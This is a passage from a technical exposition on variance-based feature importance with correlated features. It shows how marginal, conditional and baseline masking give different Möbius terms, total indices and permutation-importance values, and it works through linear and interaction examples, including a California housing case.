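| Marginal or baseline | Correlated, as in the data | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
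| Conditional | Correlated, as in the data | 6.25 | 4 | −3.25 | 7 |
| Marginal | Features sampled independently | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The Möbius term is zero only in the last row, even though the model has no interaction. Under marginal masking it is 2, because x1 and x2 tend to be high together and their contributions reinforce each other. Under conditional masking it is −3.25, because the variance for each feature alone also includes what that feature reveals about the other, and the variance for the pair does not count this shared information twice.

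In the first two rows, the Möbius term differs from the variance of the interaction component; with independent features, the two would be equal. The marginal interaction component is zero everywhere, although the Möbius term is 2. Subtracting 2.5x1 and 2x2 from F leaves the conditional interaction component, −0.5x1 − x2, which has variance 1.75. Owen and Prieur derive these conditional components for any two coefficients and any correlation, and note that their variances do not add up to the variance of the output. Here they add up to 12, while the output variance is 7, and covariances between the components account for the difference.

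In the last row, the analyst samples each feature separately, as classical methods for independent inputs do. The Möbius term is then zero, as it should be for a model without interactions, but the total is 5. The decomposition is valid, but it describes a population with uncorrelated features, so its shares are not shares of the variance in the model's actual predictions.

That artificial population can still be of interest. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider two features with equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation. Their effects nearly cancel in the training data, so dividing up the output variance assigns almost none of it to either feature. Both will matter if someone later controls them separately. For F = x1 + x2 with a correlation of −0.9, the output variance is 0.2 in the data and 2 under independent sampling.

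A conditional subset variance is guaranteed not to exceed the total only if the masking distribution matches the distribution of cases. For example, if an analyst uses the conditional predictions 2.5x1 and 2x2 but takes variances over independently sampled features, feature 1 alone appears to explain 6.25 units out of a total of 5.

### The formulas for the total index come apart

For independent features, the total index of feature i equals both ν(D) − ν(D∖i) and half the mean squared change in the output when one redraws x_i and holds the other features fixed. These two quantities can differ when features are correlated.

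In the linear example, the difference formula under marginal masking gives feature 1 a total index of 7 − 1 = 6. Redrawing x1 from its own distribution changes the output by 2(x1′ − x1), where x1′ is the new value. The mean squared change is 4 · 2 = 8, and half of that is 4.

To see where the other 2 units come from, write F as the masked prediction F_2 plus the remainder F − F_2. Then

Var(F) = Var(F_2) + Var(F − F_2) + 2 Cov(F_2, F − F_2).

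Under marginal masking, F_2 = x2 and the remainder is 2x1. The variance of F_2 is 1, the variance of the remainder is 4, and twice their covariance is 2. The difference formula assigns both the remainder's variance and the covariance term to feature 1, for a total of 6, whereas redrawing x1 measures only the remainder's variance of 4.

Under conditional masking, F_2 is the best prediction of the output from x2. Its error is uncorrelated with every function of x2, so the covariance is zero. The difference formula gives 7 − 4 = 3. Redrawing x1 from its distribution given x2, which has variance 0.75, also gives 3. *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) interprets the conditional total index as an approximation error. In the example, 3 is the smallest mean squared error with which a function of x2 alone can approximate F.

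The gap between the marginal formulas can be much larger than 2. In the earlier model 11x1 − 10x2, where feature 2 copies feature 1, the output variance is 1 and the marginal subset variance of feature 1 is 121. The difference formula therefore gives feature 2 a total index of −120, while the formula that redraws x2 gives +100. An analyst who reports a "marginal total index" therefore has to say which formula they used.

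Conditional masking avoids this ambiguity, but it allows the total index to be smaller than the subset variance. For feature 1, the total index is 3 and the subset variance is 6.25. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that with dependent inputs, the first-order effects can sum to more than the output variance and the total effects to less. Both happen in the linear example, where the output variance is 7, the subset variances of the two features sum to 10.25, and their total indices sum to 3.75.

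### What permutation importance measures

The same split affects permutation importance, which many analysts compute without any thought of variance decompositions. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, examined the versions of it in four popular software packages for random forests, each with about half a million users in 2020. They found three definitions in use. Under their assumptions, as the data grow and the forest approaches the true regression function, two of these converge to the mean squared change in the output after an independent redraw of the feature. They prove that this quantity is the sum of three terms:

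- the conditional total index
- a marginal total index, which is the average variance of the output when the feature is redrawn independently and the others stay fixed
- the mean squared difference between the conditional and marginal masked predictions, with that feature masked

For feature 1 of the linear model, the terms are 3, 4 and 1, which sum to the mean squared change of 8. The third term is 1 because the two masked predictions are 2x₂ and x₂, which differ by x₂. The remaining definition averages the output over many redraws before comparing it with the original prediction, which removes the second term and leaves 3 + 1 = 4. Two packages could therefore report 8 and 4 for the same feature and model, and neither value is the conditional index, which is 3.

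For independent features, the third term is zero and the other two are equal, so the definitions differ only by a factor of 2. They also differ only by this factor for additive models with correlated features, but all three then measure the marginal total index instead of the conditional one. If a model has both interactions and correlated features, the definitions can rank its features differently.

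Bénard and colleagues argue that the conditional total index is the right one for choosing a small set of predictive features. If two features carry nearly the same information, both have a small index, and either one can be dropped. A small index is misleading when the goal is to list every influential feature, because both features in such a pair would be missed.

Zhu and Apley consider this loss of importance as serious a problem as predictions for impossible rows. In a linear model with standard normal features, the conditional total index of a feature with coefficient β is β²(1 − ρ²) if its only correlation is ρ with one other feature. For example, two features might have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, while an independent third feature has a coefficient of 0.4. The conditional total indices are then about 0.10 for each of the first two and 0.16 for the third, so the feature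 with the smallest coefficient ranks first.

Under both rules, the same features have no effect once the others are known, provided that the data have no gaps. Bénard and colleagues prove that a feature's marginal total index is zero exactly when its conditional one is, if the features lie in a bounded box and their density stays above some positive constant throughout it. The density condition fails if one feature is an exact copy of another.

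Accumulated local effects can avoid both the impossible rows and the loss of importance. For each value of x1, the analyst takes the cases near that value, changes x1 slightly in each, and averages the resulting rates of change in the prediction. Adding up these averages along the range of x1 gives a curve whose variance measures the feature's importance. In the linear example, the rate of change is always 2, so the curve is 2x1 and its variance is 4. This equals the marginal value, although the model receives only rows close to real ones.

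### A product of two features

The linear model gives the same variances under baseline and marginal masking, but a model with an interaction gives different variances under all three rules. Let F = x1x2, with the same standard normal features and correlation of 0.5. The mean output is 0.5 and the average of x1²x2² is 1.5, so the output variance is 1.5 − 0.5² = 1.25.

| Masking rule | F_1 | ν({1}) = ν({2}) | Möbius term m({1,2}) |
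|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Conditional | 0.5x1² | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Baseline at (1, 1) | x1 | 1 | −0.75 |

Under marginal masking, x2 averages zero whatever the value of x1, so the positive and negative values of the product x1x2 cancel. Neither feature alone explains any of the variance, and all of it is attributed to the pair.

With conditional masking, the products no longer cancel. When x1 is far from zero, x2 probably has the same sign, so the expected product is positive. It equals x1 · 0.5x1 = 0.5x1². The square of a standard normal variable has variance 2, so ν({1}) = 0.25 · 2 = 0.5. Feature 1 alone explains 40% of the output variance because its distance from zero predicts the size of the product.

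Baseline masking holds x2 at 1, which reduces the product to x1, with variance 1. For a general reference (b1, b2), the masked prediction is b2x1 and its variance is b2². The variance would therefore be 0 for a reference at the mean and 9 for one at (3, 3), more than seven times the variance of the output. The Möbius term would be negative even if the two features were independent, because the output variance would then be 1 and the term would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

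Averaging the baseline variances over many reference points need not give the marginal variance. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that marginal masking is the average of baseline masking over reference points drawn from the data. Marginal masking therefore averages the predictions first and takes the variance afterwards. When b2 has mean zero, the baseline predictions b2x1 average to zero, so the marginal variance is 0, but their separate variances b2² average to 1.

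The same paper gives two ways to compute ν(S) from the conditional predictions for single cases. The analyst can take the variance of F_S over all cases or average its squared distance from the mean output. The two results agree because conditional masking preserves the mean, but marginal masking may not. In the product example, F_1 is always 0 but the mean output is 0.5, so the variance of F_1 is 0 while its mean squared distance from the mean output is 0.25.

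Accumulated local effects give a different variance, 0.125. The rate of change of x1x2 with respect to x1 is x2, which averages 0.5x1 among cases with a given x1. Integrating this average over x1 gives the curve 0.25x1² plus a constant. Its variance is a quarter of the conditional subset variance because the method counts only changes in the output that come from changing x1 itself, not from the accompanying differences in x2.

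### When subset variance equals a gain in accuracy

Subset variance is computed without the true outcome Y, but in one important case it equals a gain in accuracy. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, which measures a feature by how much it reduces the expected loss. Covert, Lundberg and Lee show that when the loss is squared error, masking is conditional and the model is ideal, knowing the features in S reduces the expected loss by ν(S).

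The ideal model is the true regression function, F(x) = E[Y | X = x], for which conditional masking gives F_S = E[Y | X_S]. Someone who knows no features and guesses the mean has an expected squared error of Var(Y). With F_S, the error falls to E[Var(Y | X_S)]. By the law of total variance, the reduction is

Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | X_S)] = Var(E[Y | X_S]) = ν(S).

Suppose that Y is 2x1 + x2 plus independent noise with variance 1, and that the features are correlated at 0.5 as before. Always predicting the mean of Y gives a mean squared error of 8. Predicting 2.5x1 instead lowers the error to 1.75. The reduction of 6.25 is the conditional subset variance of feature 1.

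To see what goes wrong in other cases, compare F_S with a constant guess at the mean of Y, and assume that F has the same mean. Expanding the squares gives

reduction in error = 2 Cov(Y, F_S) − ν(S) − (E[F_S] − E[F])².

The result is ν(S) if the covariance of Y and F_S equals ν(S) and masking leaves the mean unchanged. The ideal model with conditional masking meets both conditions.

A model that exaggerates a real effect fails the first condition. If Y is x1 plus noise and F = 2x1, the subset variance of feature 1 is 4, but the covariance is only 2. The reduction in error is therefore 2 · 2 − 4 = 0, so the model's predictions are no more accurate than a constant even though they vary a great deal with x1.

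With marginal masking, the variance of a subset can differ from the reduction in error it provides, even for an ideal model. In the linear example, the marginal prediction from feature 1 is 2x1, which reduces the error by 6 but has a variance of 4. The prediction from feature 2 reduces the error by 3 and has a variance of 1. If the true regression function is x1x2, the marginal prediction from either feature is always 0, although the mean outcome is 0.5. The error is then 0.25 larger with one feature than with none.

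Fumagalli and colleagues found such negative values for a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. Under marginal masking, its predictions were worse with latitude or longitude alone than with no features, although the two together were important for accuracy. They advise caution in interpreting the gain in accuracy from a single feature when masking breaks the dependence between features.

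Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional masking but sample marginally in their experiments because conditional sampling is difficult. They call the marginal approximation undesirable and acknowledge that it loses the link with the information in the data. The approximation changes how the total score is divided among the features but not the total itself, because it doesn't affect the model with all features or the model with none.

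The measure also depends on the loss. For a classifier that gives the true class probabilities, the reduction in expected cross-entropy from knowing X_S is the mutual information between Y and X_S. This is how much the features reduce uncertainty about the class, and it is generally not a variance.

Even when a model is not ideal, conditional subset variance measures how accurately the features in S predict the model's output. Covert and colleagues note that sensitivity analysis is the special case of SAGE in which the outcome to predict is the model's own output. Replacing Y with F(X) makes every model ideal, and ν(S) is then the reduction in squared error from using X_S to predict F(X). *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses an equivalent measure, the negative of the mean squared difference between F and F_S. It is 0 with all features and −Var(F)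 with none. Under conditional masking it equals ν(S) − Var(F) for every S, so adding a feature raises both measures by the same amount.

The conditional Möbius term of −3.25 can also be interpreted in terms of prediction. The two features reduce the error by 6.25 and 4 separately but by only 7 together, which is 3.25 less than the sum. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) splits this kind of difference into interactions, the covariance of the main effects, and "cross-predictability", the part of each main effect that the other feature could also explain. The linear model has no interactions. The covariance contributes 2 units to each separate score and 2 to the joint score, so the sum of the separate scores counts it twice. Cross-predictability accounts for the other 1.25 units, because feature 1 explains 0.25 units of the variance of x2 and feature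 2 explains 1 unit of the variance of 2x1.

### An experiment with rising correlation

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the three rules on a model with four standard normal features, every pair of which had the same correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The outcome was

2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

plus a little noise, so feature 4 had no effect. For each correlation they drew 10,000 cases and fitted a linear model with the correct interaction terms, which explained over 99% of the variance in test data. They used the true conditional distributions for conditional masking and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. Errors in the fitted model or in the estimated correlations therefore cannot explain much of the difference between the rules.

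The experiment explains a single prediction, the one where all four features equal 1, rather than the variance over a population. For each feature, the researchers measured how much the masked prediction changes when the feature is added first, with all others masked, and when it is added last. The table gives the exact values for a perfectly fitted model, with the baseline at the mean. Feature 2 has the same values as feature 1.

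| Rule and feature | Added first, at correlation 0 / 0.5 / 0.9 | Added last, at correlation 0 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, feature 1 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| Baseline, feature 3 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Baseline, feature 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Marginal, feature 1 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| Marginal, feature 3 | 2 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Marginal, feature 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
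| Conditional, feature 1 | 2 / 4.5 / 6.5 | 4 / 1 / 0.14 |
| Conditional, feature 3 | 2 / 4.5 / 6.5 | 3 / 0.75 / 0.11 |
| Conditional, feature 4 | 0 / 3.5 / 6.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The masking rules agree when the features are uncorrelated. As the correlation ρ rises, the baseline values stay the same, and the only marginal value that changes is the one for feature 3 when it is added first. It changes because feature 3 multiplies the product of features 1 and 2 in the three-way term, and marginal masking samples those two features jointly, so their product averages ρ instead of 0.

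The conditional values change the most. At a correlation of 0.9, each feature contains most of the information in the others, so all four have nearly the same large effect when added first, including the one the model does not use. Each has almost no effect when added last, because the other three already contain most of its information. An analyst who saw only one of these sets of effects would conclude that every feature matters or that none does, depending on the set.

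For this model, the variances follow a pattern similar to the results for one case, although the midday delivery example showed that this need not happen. Feature 4, which the model does not use, has a marginal subset variance of zero at every correlation. Its conditional subset variance is 35% of the output variance at a correlation of 0.5 and 85% at 0.9.

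## Covariance terms when features are correlated

The linear model 2x1 + x2 has no interaction, yet at a correlation of 0.5 its joint Möbius term is 2 under marginal masking and −3.25 under conditional masking. Both values come from covariances between components. When features are independent, these covariances are zero under either rule, so the Möbius term of a group is the variance of its component. Fumagalli and colleagues prove which covariances enter each group's Möbius term when features are correlated.

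### The formula and its proof

For every non-empty group of features S,

m(S) = Var(f_S) + Σ Cov(f_L, f_L′), summed over all ordered pairs of different subsets L and L′ whose union is S.

The pairs (L, L′) and (L′, L) count separately, so each covariance enters twice. For a single feature, the only other subset is the empty set, whose component is a constant, so m({i}) = Var(f_i). For two features,

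m({1,2}) = Var(f_12) + 2 Cov(f_1, f_2) + 2 Cov(f_1, f_12) + 2 Cov(f_2, f_12).

The number of covariances grows quickly, to 12 for a group of three features and 39 for a group of four.

The proof starts with the masked prediction F_T, which is the sum of the components f_L over all L ⊆ T. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. So ν(T) is the sum of Cov(f_L, f_L′) over all L, L′ ⊆ T.

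We can group these pairs by their union, because two subsets both lie inside T exactly when their union does. If c(S) is the sum of the covariances of all pairs whose union is S, then ν(T) is the sum of c(S) over all S ⊆ T. The Möbius terms m(S) also sum to ν(T) over all S ⊆ T, for every T, and ν determines them uniquely. Therefore m(S) = c(S), which is the formula.

Fumagalli and colleagues state the result for conditional masking, but their proof requires only that F_T is the sum of its components, which is true by definition under any masking rule. The formula therefore also holds for marginal and baseline masking, and for variances over any distribution of cases.

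Each covariance enters the Möbius term of exactly one group. For example, the covariance of f_12 and f_23 enters the term of {1,2,3}, even if the component f_123 is zero.

### Checking the formula on two features

For F = 2x1 + x2 at a correlation of 0.5, the conditional components are the main effects 2.5x1 and 2x2 and the joint component −0.5x1 − x2, which has a variance of 1.75. The covariance of the two main effects is 2.5 · 2 · 0.5 = 2.5, and the covariance of each main effect with the joint component is −2.5. The joint term is the variance of the joint component plus twice the sum of the three covariances, which is 1.75 + 2(2.5 − 2.5 − 2.5) = −3.25. The marginal components are 2x1, x2 and 0, so the joint term is twice the covariance of 2x1 and x2, or 2 · (2 · 0.5) = 2.

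Under baseline masking, covariances can appear even when the features are independent. An example is F = x1x2 with independent standard normal features and the reference (1, 1). Apart from a constant, the components are x1 − 1, x2 − 1 and (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1). The joint component has a variance of 3 and a covariance of −1 with each main effect. Each covariance counts twice, so the joint term is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

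Conditional masking allows a shortcut for pairs. The difference between F_12 and F_1 is f_2 + f_12. It averages zero at every value of x1, so it is uncorrelated with f_1, and Cov(f_1, f_12) must equal −Cov(f_1, f_2). The same argument applies to feature 2, and the formula reduces to

m({1,2}) = Var(f_12) − 2 Cov(f_1, f_2).

In the linear example, this is 1.75 − 2 · 2.5 = −3.25 again. The covariance of the main effects enters with a minus sign here but with a plus sign in an additive model under marginal masking, so the two rules can give terms of opposite sign for the same model and data.

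*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives the conditional subset variances of a linear model with two normal features. For the model 2x1 + x2, where the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, these variances are (2 + ρ)² for x1 and (1 + 2ρ)² for x2. Subtracting both from the output variance of 5 + 4ρ gives a conditional joint term of −4ρ − 5ρ². The marginal joint term is 4ρ.

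| Correlation ρ | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Marginal joint term | −3.6 | −3.2 | −2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Conditional joint term | −0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.45 | −3.25 |

The conditional term is positive for correlations between −0.8 and 0. In this range, the two features together predict the output better than the sum of their separate contributions suggests, because each one alone leaves out an opposing effect. An analyst who read every positive term as an interaction would mistakenly find one in this purely additive model.

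The size of the term also does not reliably indicate how strong the correlation is, since it is −0.45 at correlations of both 0.1 and −0.9. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for normally distributed variables. It measures "net synergy", the information that two sources give jointly about a target minus what they give separately, and finds that a negative value does not necessarily mean the sources are highly correlated.

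### Terms for interactions that the formula lacks

With three features, covariances can also enter the terms of groups that have no interaction in the model. Iooss and Prieur study F = x1 + x2x3 with normal features, where x1 and x3 have correlation ρ and x2 is independent of both. The only interaction in the formula is between x2 and x3. If all three features are standard normal, the output variance is 2 for any ρ.

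| Subset S | Conditional component f_S | Conditional ν(S) | Conditional m(S) | Marginal m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | ρx3 | ρ² | ρ² | 0 |
| {1,2} | ρx1x2 | 1 + ρ² | ρ² | 0 |
| {1,3} | −ρx3 | 1 | −ρ² | 0 |
| {2,3} | x2x3 | 1 + ρ² | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | −ρx1x2 | 2 | −ρ² | 0 |

Under conditional masking, the groups {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} all have nonzero terms. At a correlation of 0.8, each term has a magnitude equal to 32% of the output variance, and two of the three are negative.

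The term for {1,2} arises because x1 is correlated with x3, which is multiplied by x2. Given x1 and x2, the expected value of x2x3 is ρx1x2, which varies from case to case. The whole term is the variance of the component f_12, with no covariance contribution.

The term for {1,3} corrects a double count. Feature 3 alone explains ρ² of the variance because it helps predict x1, but it adds nothing to the expected output once x1 is known.

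The component for {1,2,3} has variance ρ². Its covariance with each of f_12 and f_23 is −ρ², and the covariance between f_12 and f_23 is ρ². The term is therefore ρ² + 2(ρ² − ρ² − ρ²) = −ρ².

Marginal masking gives exactly the two terms one would expect from the formula, but only because x2 has mean zero. If x2 had a mean of 1, feature 3 would have a main effect of x3, which is correlated with x1, so {1,3} would have a marginal term of 2ρ. For any additive model, marginal masking gives a term of 2 Cov(f_i, f_j) for each pair and no terms for larger groups.

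Conditional masking can give larger groups a nonzero term even in a simple additive model. Let F = x1, with variance 1, and let features 2 and 3 be exact copies of feature 1. Every non-empty group then explains all the variance, so the Möbius terms are 1 for each single feature, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. The triple term only corrects for the pair terms, which subtract the shared variance three times.

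### What the terms still mean

In *On the coalitional decomposition of parameters of interest*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove that with conditional masking the Möbius terms sum to the output variance, whatever the dependence between the features. They call a decomposition "fractional" if every term has the same sign as the total, because only then can one read the terms as shares. Independence between the features guarantees this property, and the paper interprets the terms as interaction effects only in that case. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) likewise cautions against reading the indices as percentages of variance when inputs are correlated, because the indices can then be negative.

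Summing to the output variance is a weak requirement. Mazo (2024), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, points out that if one assigned that variance to the full set of features and arbitrary numbers to all other groups, inclusion-exclusion would still produce terms with the right sum. The terms are therefore only as meaningful as the subset variances used to compute them.

Mazo also questions starting from subset variances and prefers total indices, because a group's conditional total index is zero exactly when the remaining features determine the output. This choice can change the sign of the result. In the linear example, the conditional total indices of the two features are 3 and 0.75, and the total index of the pair is 7. Inclusion-exclusion then gives 7 − 3 − 0.75 = 3.25, whereas subset variances give −3.25. With two features, the sign always reverses. Starting from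 subset variances does no harm when the features are independent, because they are then known to give the variance of the interaction, but when the features are correlated, neither sign by itself identifies an interaction.

One way to reduce the problem is to redefine the components so that they are hierarchically orthogonal, which removes the covariances between each component and the components for smaller subsets of its features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) traces this idea to work by Charles Stone in 1994.

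### An interaction that cancels out

A Möbius term can also be zero when the model has a strong interaction. Let

F = x1 + x2 + √6 · x1x2,

with standard normal features at a correlation of 0.5. The sum x1 + x2 has variance 3 and the product term has variance 6 · 1.25 = 7.5. The two are uncorrelated, so the output variance is 10.5, of which the product term makes up 71%.

Given x1 alone, the expected value of x2 is 0.5x1, so the masked prediction is F_1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5√6 · x1². The linear term has variance 2.25 and the quadratic term has variance 1.5 · 2 = 3. The two terms are uncorrelated, so ν({1}) = 2.25 + 3 = 5.25, and by symmetry ν({2}) = 5.25. The conditional Möbius term is therefore 10.5 − 5.25 − 5.25 = 0.

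The joint component f_12 has a variance of 3.75, and the two main effects have a covariance of 1.875. The two terms in m({1,2}) = Var(f_12) − 2 Cov(f_1, f_2) therefore cancel, giving 3.75 − 2(1.875) = 0.

The Möbius term is exactly zero only when the coefficient is √6 ≈ 2.45, but it stays small over a wide range. It is −6% of the output variance when the coefficient is 2 and +5% when it is 3. The product term makes up 63% of the variance in the first case and 79% in the second. An analyst who screened for interactions by keeping only pairs with a large Möbius term would probably discard this pair.

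At higher correlations, even a pure interaction can have a negative joint term. For F = x1x2, the conditional joint term is 1 − 3ρ², which is negative when the correlation exceeds about 0.58 in either direction. At a correlation of 0.8, the output variance is 1.64 and each feature alone explains 1.28, so the joint term is 1.64 − 2(1.28) = −0.92. It is negative because each feature indicates the size of the other so well that their separate predictions overlap heavily.

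Marginal masking reveals the interaction in the first model, where the joint term is 10.5 − 1 − 1 = 8.5, but it can hide others. At a correlation of −0.5, the model x1 + x2 + √0.8 · x1x2 has an output variance of 2 and marginal subset variances of 1 and 1. Its marginal joint term is zero because the variance of the interaction, 1, and twice the covariance of the main effects, −1, cancel. The conditional joint term is 0.7.

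Information theory has a similar problem. Its "interaction information" is positive when two inputs together provide more information about the output than they do separately (synergy) and negative when they provide the same information (redundancy). *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) notes that this quantity measures only the difference between synergy and redundancy, so when inputs are highly correlated, the redundancy can cancel out the synergy. One response is to look for separate, non-negative measures of synergy and redundancy.

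For a pair of features, an analyst can similarly report Var(f_12) and the covariances separately. Marginal components are more useful here. In the model with √6, the marginal component f_12 has a variance of 7.5. The conditional component is nonzero even in the linear model, so a nonzero value alone is not evidence of an interaction.

### When adding a feature lowers the variance

A negative conditional Möbius term does not mean that adding a feature has reduced the explained variance. Under conditional masking, that cannot happen. Let j be a feature outside S. The change in the prediction from adding it, F_{S∪j} − F_S, averages zero among cases with the same values in S. It is therefore uncorrelated with F_S, and

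ν(S ∪ {j}) = ν(S) + Var(F_{S∪j} − F_S).

The last term is a variance and cannot be negative, so adding features never lowers the subset variance. The subset variance also never exceeds the output variance. In the linear example at a correlation of 0.5, adding feature 2 to feature 1 raises the subset variance by 0.75, although the Möbius term is −3.25.

This also limits how negative a pair's joint term can be. Two features together explain at least as much variance as either one alone, so their joint term cannot be lower than minus the smaller of their two subset variances. In the example, the limit is −4.

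Under marginal masking, unlike conditional masking, the variance of a feature subset can exceed the output variance. For F = 2x1 + x2, where the features have unit variance and a correlation of −0.9, the output variance is 4 + 1 − 3.6 = 1.4 because the two features largely offset each other. Masking feature 2 leaves 2x1, whose variance of 4 is 286% of the output variance. Adding feature 2 back lowers the subset variance by 2.6. Under conditional masking, the subset variances are 1.21 for feature 1 and 0.64 for feature 2, both below the total.

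The marginal prediction varies more than the output because masking removes an offsetting influence. The figure of 4 correctly measures how the output responds when x1 varies independently of x2, but it is not a share of the output variance.

For the same reason, the difference formula gives feature 2 a negative marginal total index, 1.4 − 4 = −2.6. Owen and Prieur note a related problem with the variance of partial sums, which is the marginal subset variance of a linear model. Dividing the total according to these variances can give a negative share to a feature that is negatively correlated with another feature of much greater variance.

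### The negative term for latitude and longitude

Fumagalli and colleagues found a negative joint term using real data. They trained an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict median house prices in California from location, income and other features. The model explained about 83% of the variance in test data. They then computed marginal subset variances, averaging each masked prediction over 512 replacement draws.

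Latitude and longitude each had a large subset variance, but their joint Möbius term was negative. Fumagalli and colleagues interpret this as a sign of redundancy. Redundancy would normally mean that both coordinates carry much the same information about the price, so either could replace the other.

The covariance formula does not support this reading. In the additive model F = x1 + x2 with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9, each feature alone explains 95% of the output variance, so the two are highly redundant. At a correlation of −0.9, each alone explains only 5%, and predicting the output well requires both.

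| Correlation | Output variance | Marginal joint term | Conditional joint term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (each feature can nearly replace the other) | 3.8 | 1.8 | −3.42 |
| −0.9 (the features offset each other) | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.18 |

Under marginal masking, redundancy gives a positive covariance term in this model, and a negative term means that the effects offset each other. Redundancy gives a negative term under conditional masking, which Fumagalli and colleagues did not use in this experiment.

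Geography also makes offsetting effects plausible. California's coast runs from north-west to south-east, so places further north tend to lie further west. Going north at a fixed longitude or east at a fixed latitude generally leads inland, where houses are usually cheaper. If the model's average prediction falls both northwards and eastwards, a northern location has a low latitude effect but, being further west, a high longitude effect, so the covariance of the two main effects is negative.

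Two other analyses of the same data fit this explanation. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) finds that the average predictions of an XGBoost model change largely in one direction along each coordinate, and that the joint effect of the two coordinates contains the finer pattern of locations. *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (2018) defines the components differently and reports their variances and covariances separately. The variance of the latitude effect is 70% of the total, but its covariances with other components subtract 54 percentage points. For longitude, the figures are 66% and 52 points. A negative covariance between these two effects would lower both shares by the same amount, which would explain why the reductions are similar.

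This evidence is indirect, because the second analysis uses a different model and the first does not report covariances. The joint term in the XGBoost experiment also includes the covariance of each main effect with the interaction component, and these covariances could contribute to the negative sign. One could settle this by computing the components from the masked predictions for latitude, longitude and the pair, and reporting their variances and covariances separately.

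Whatever the exact split, the negative term is not evidence against an interaction between the coordinates. The variance of the interaction component enters the formula with a plus sign, so negative covariances must have outweighed it. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* uses these data as a test because nearness to the coast, which depends on both coordinates, is so important. Results from the neural network that Fumagalli and colleagues trained on the same data also suggest that the coordinates are not redundant, since neither alone improved its predictions.

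Similar caution applies to their result for median income. This feature had almost no subset variance of its own but a large effect when masked last, which they attribute to higher-order interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude. They may well be right, but covariances can also create such a gap. In the linear model 2x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.5 between the features, feature 2 has a marginal subset variance of 1 but an effect of 7 − 4 = 3 when masked last, even though the model has no interactions.

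## Decompositions designed for correlated features

A masking rule determines the components only indirectly, which is why conditional masking gives the additive model 2x1 + x2 a joint component of −0.5x1 − x2. Another approach is to choose a property that main effects and interactions should have, then look for components that have it. In 2007, Giles Hooker turned Charles Stone's 1994 version of this idea into a constrained least-squares problem. Owen and Prieur call the result the Stone-Hooker ANOVA.

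### Hierarchical orthogonality

The components f_S must add up to F, and each must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its features. The second condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, means that f_S averages zero among all cases that share the same values of X_T, for every strict subset T of S. A main effect therefore has mean zero, and a joint component f_12 averages zero at every value of x1 and at every value of x2.

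For F = 2x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.5 between the features, the components are 2x1, x2 and 0. The conditional joint component fails the test because its covariance with 2.5x1, a function of feature 1 alone, is −2.5 rather than 0.

The condition removes the covariance between a component and any component defined on a subset of its features, such as f_12 and f_1. It leaves the covariance between two components when neither feature set contains the other, such as f_1 and f_2, or f_12 and f_13. In the example, the two main effects still have a covariance of 1.

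Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, compute the components for two features by alternating between them. The average of F at a fixed x1 contains f_1 and whatever f_2 contributes through the correlation:

E[F | X1] − f_∅ = f_1 + E[f_2 | X1],

and the same holds with the features exchanged. Starting from f_2 = 0, the first equation gives f_1 = 2.5x1, which is the conditional main effect. The second then gives f_2 = 2x2 − 1.25x2 = 0.75x2. Another round gives 2.125x1 and 0.9375x2. Each round cuts the remaining error to a quarter, the square of the correlation, so the functions approach 2x1 and x2.

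For additive models, these components equal the marginal ones, apart from constants. The two approaches differ when there is an interaction. An example is F = x1x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation ρ. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) gives the main effects of F as a(x1² − 1) and a(x2² − 1), with a = ρ/(1 + ρ²). Like the conditional main effects of F, they arise because the distance of one feature from zero helps to predict the product. The joint component is F minus the main effects and the mean. At a correlation of 0.5, a is 0.4, each main effect has a variance of 0.32, their covariance is 0.08 and the joint component has a variance of 0.45. The three variances and twice the covariance add up to the output variance, 0.32 + 0.32 + 2 · 0.08 + 0.45 = 1.25.

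The formula x1x2 is a pure interaction, yet the joint component accounts for only 36% of the variance, and for only 1% at a correlation of 0.9. With two features, the variance of f_12 is the smallest mean squared error that any additive model can achieve in approximating F on the actual population. A small value therefore means that the interaction hardly matters for the cases that occur, even if it is large in the formula.

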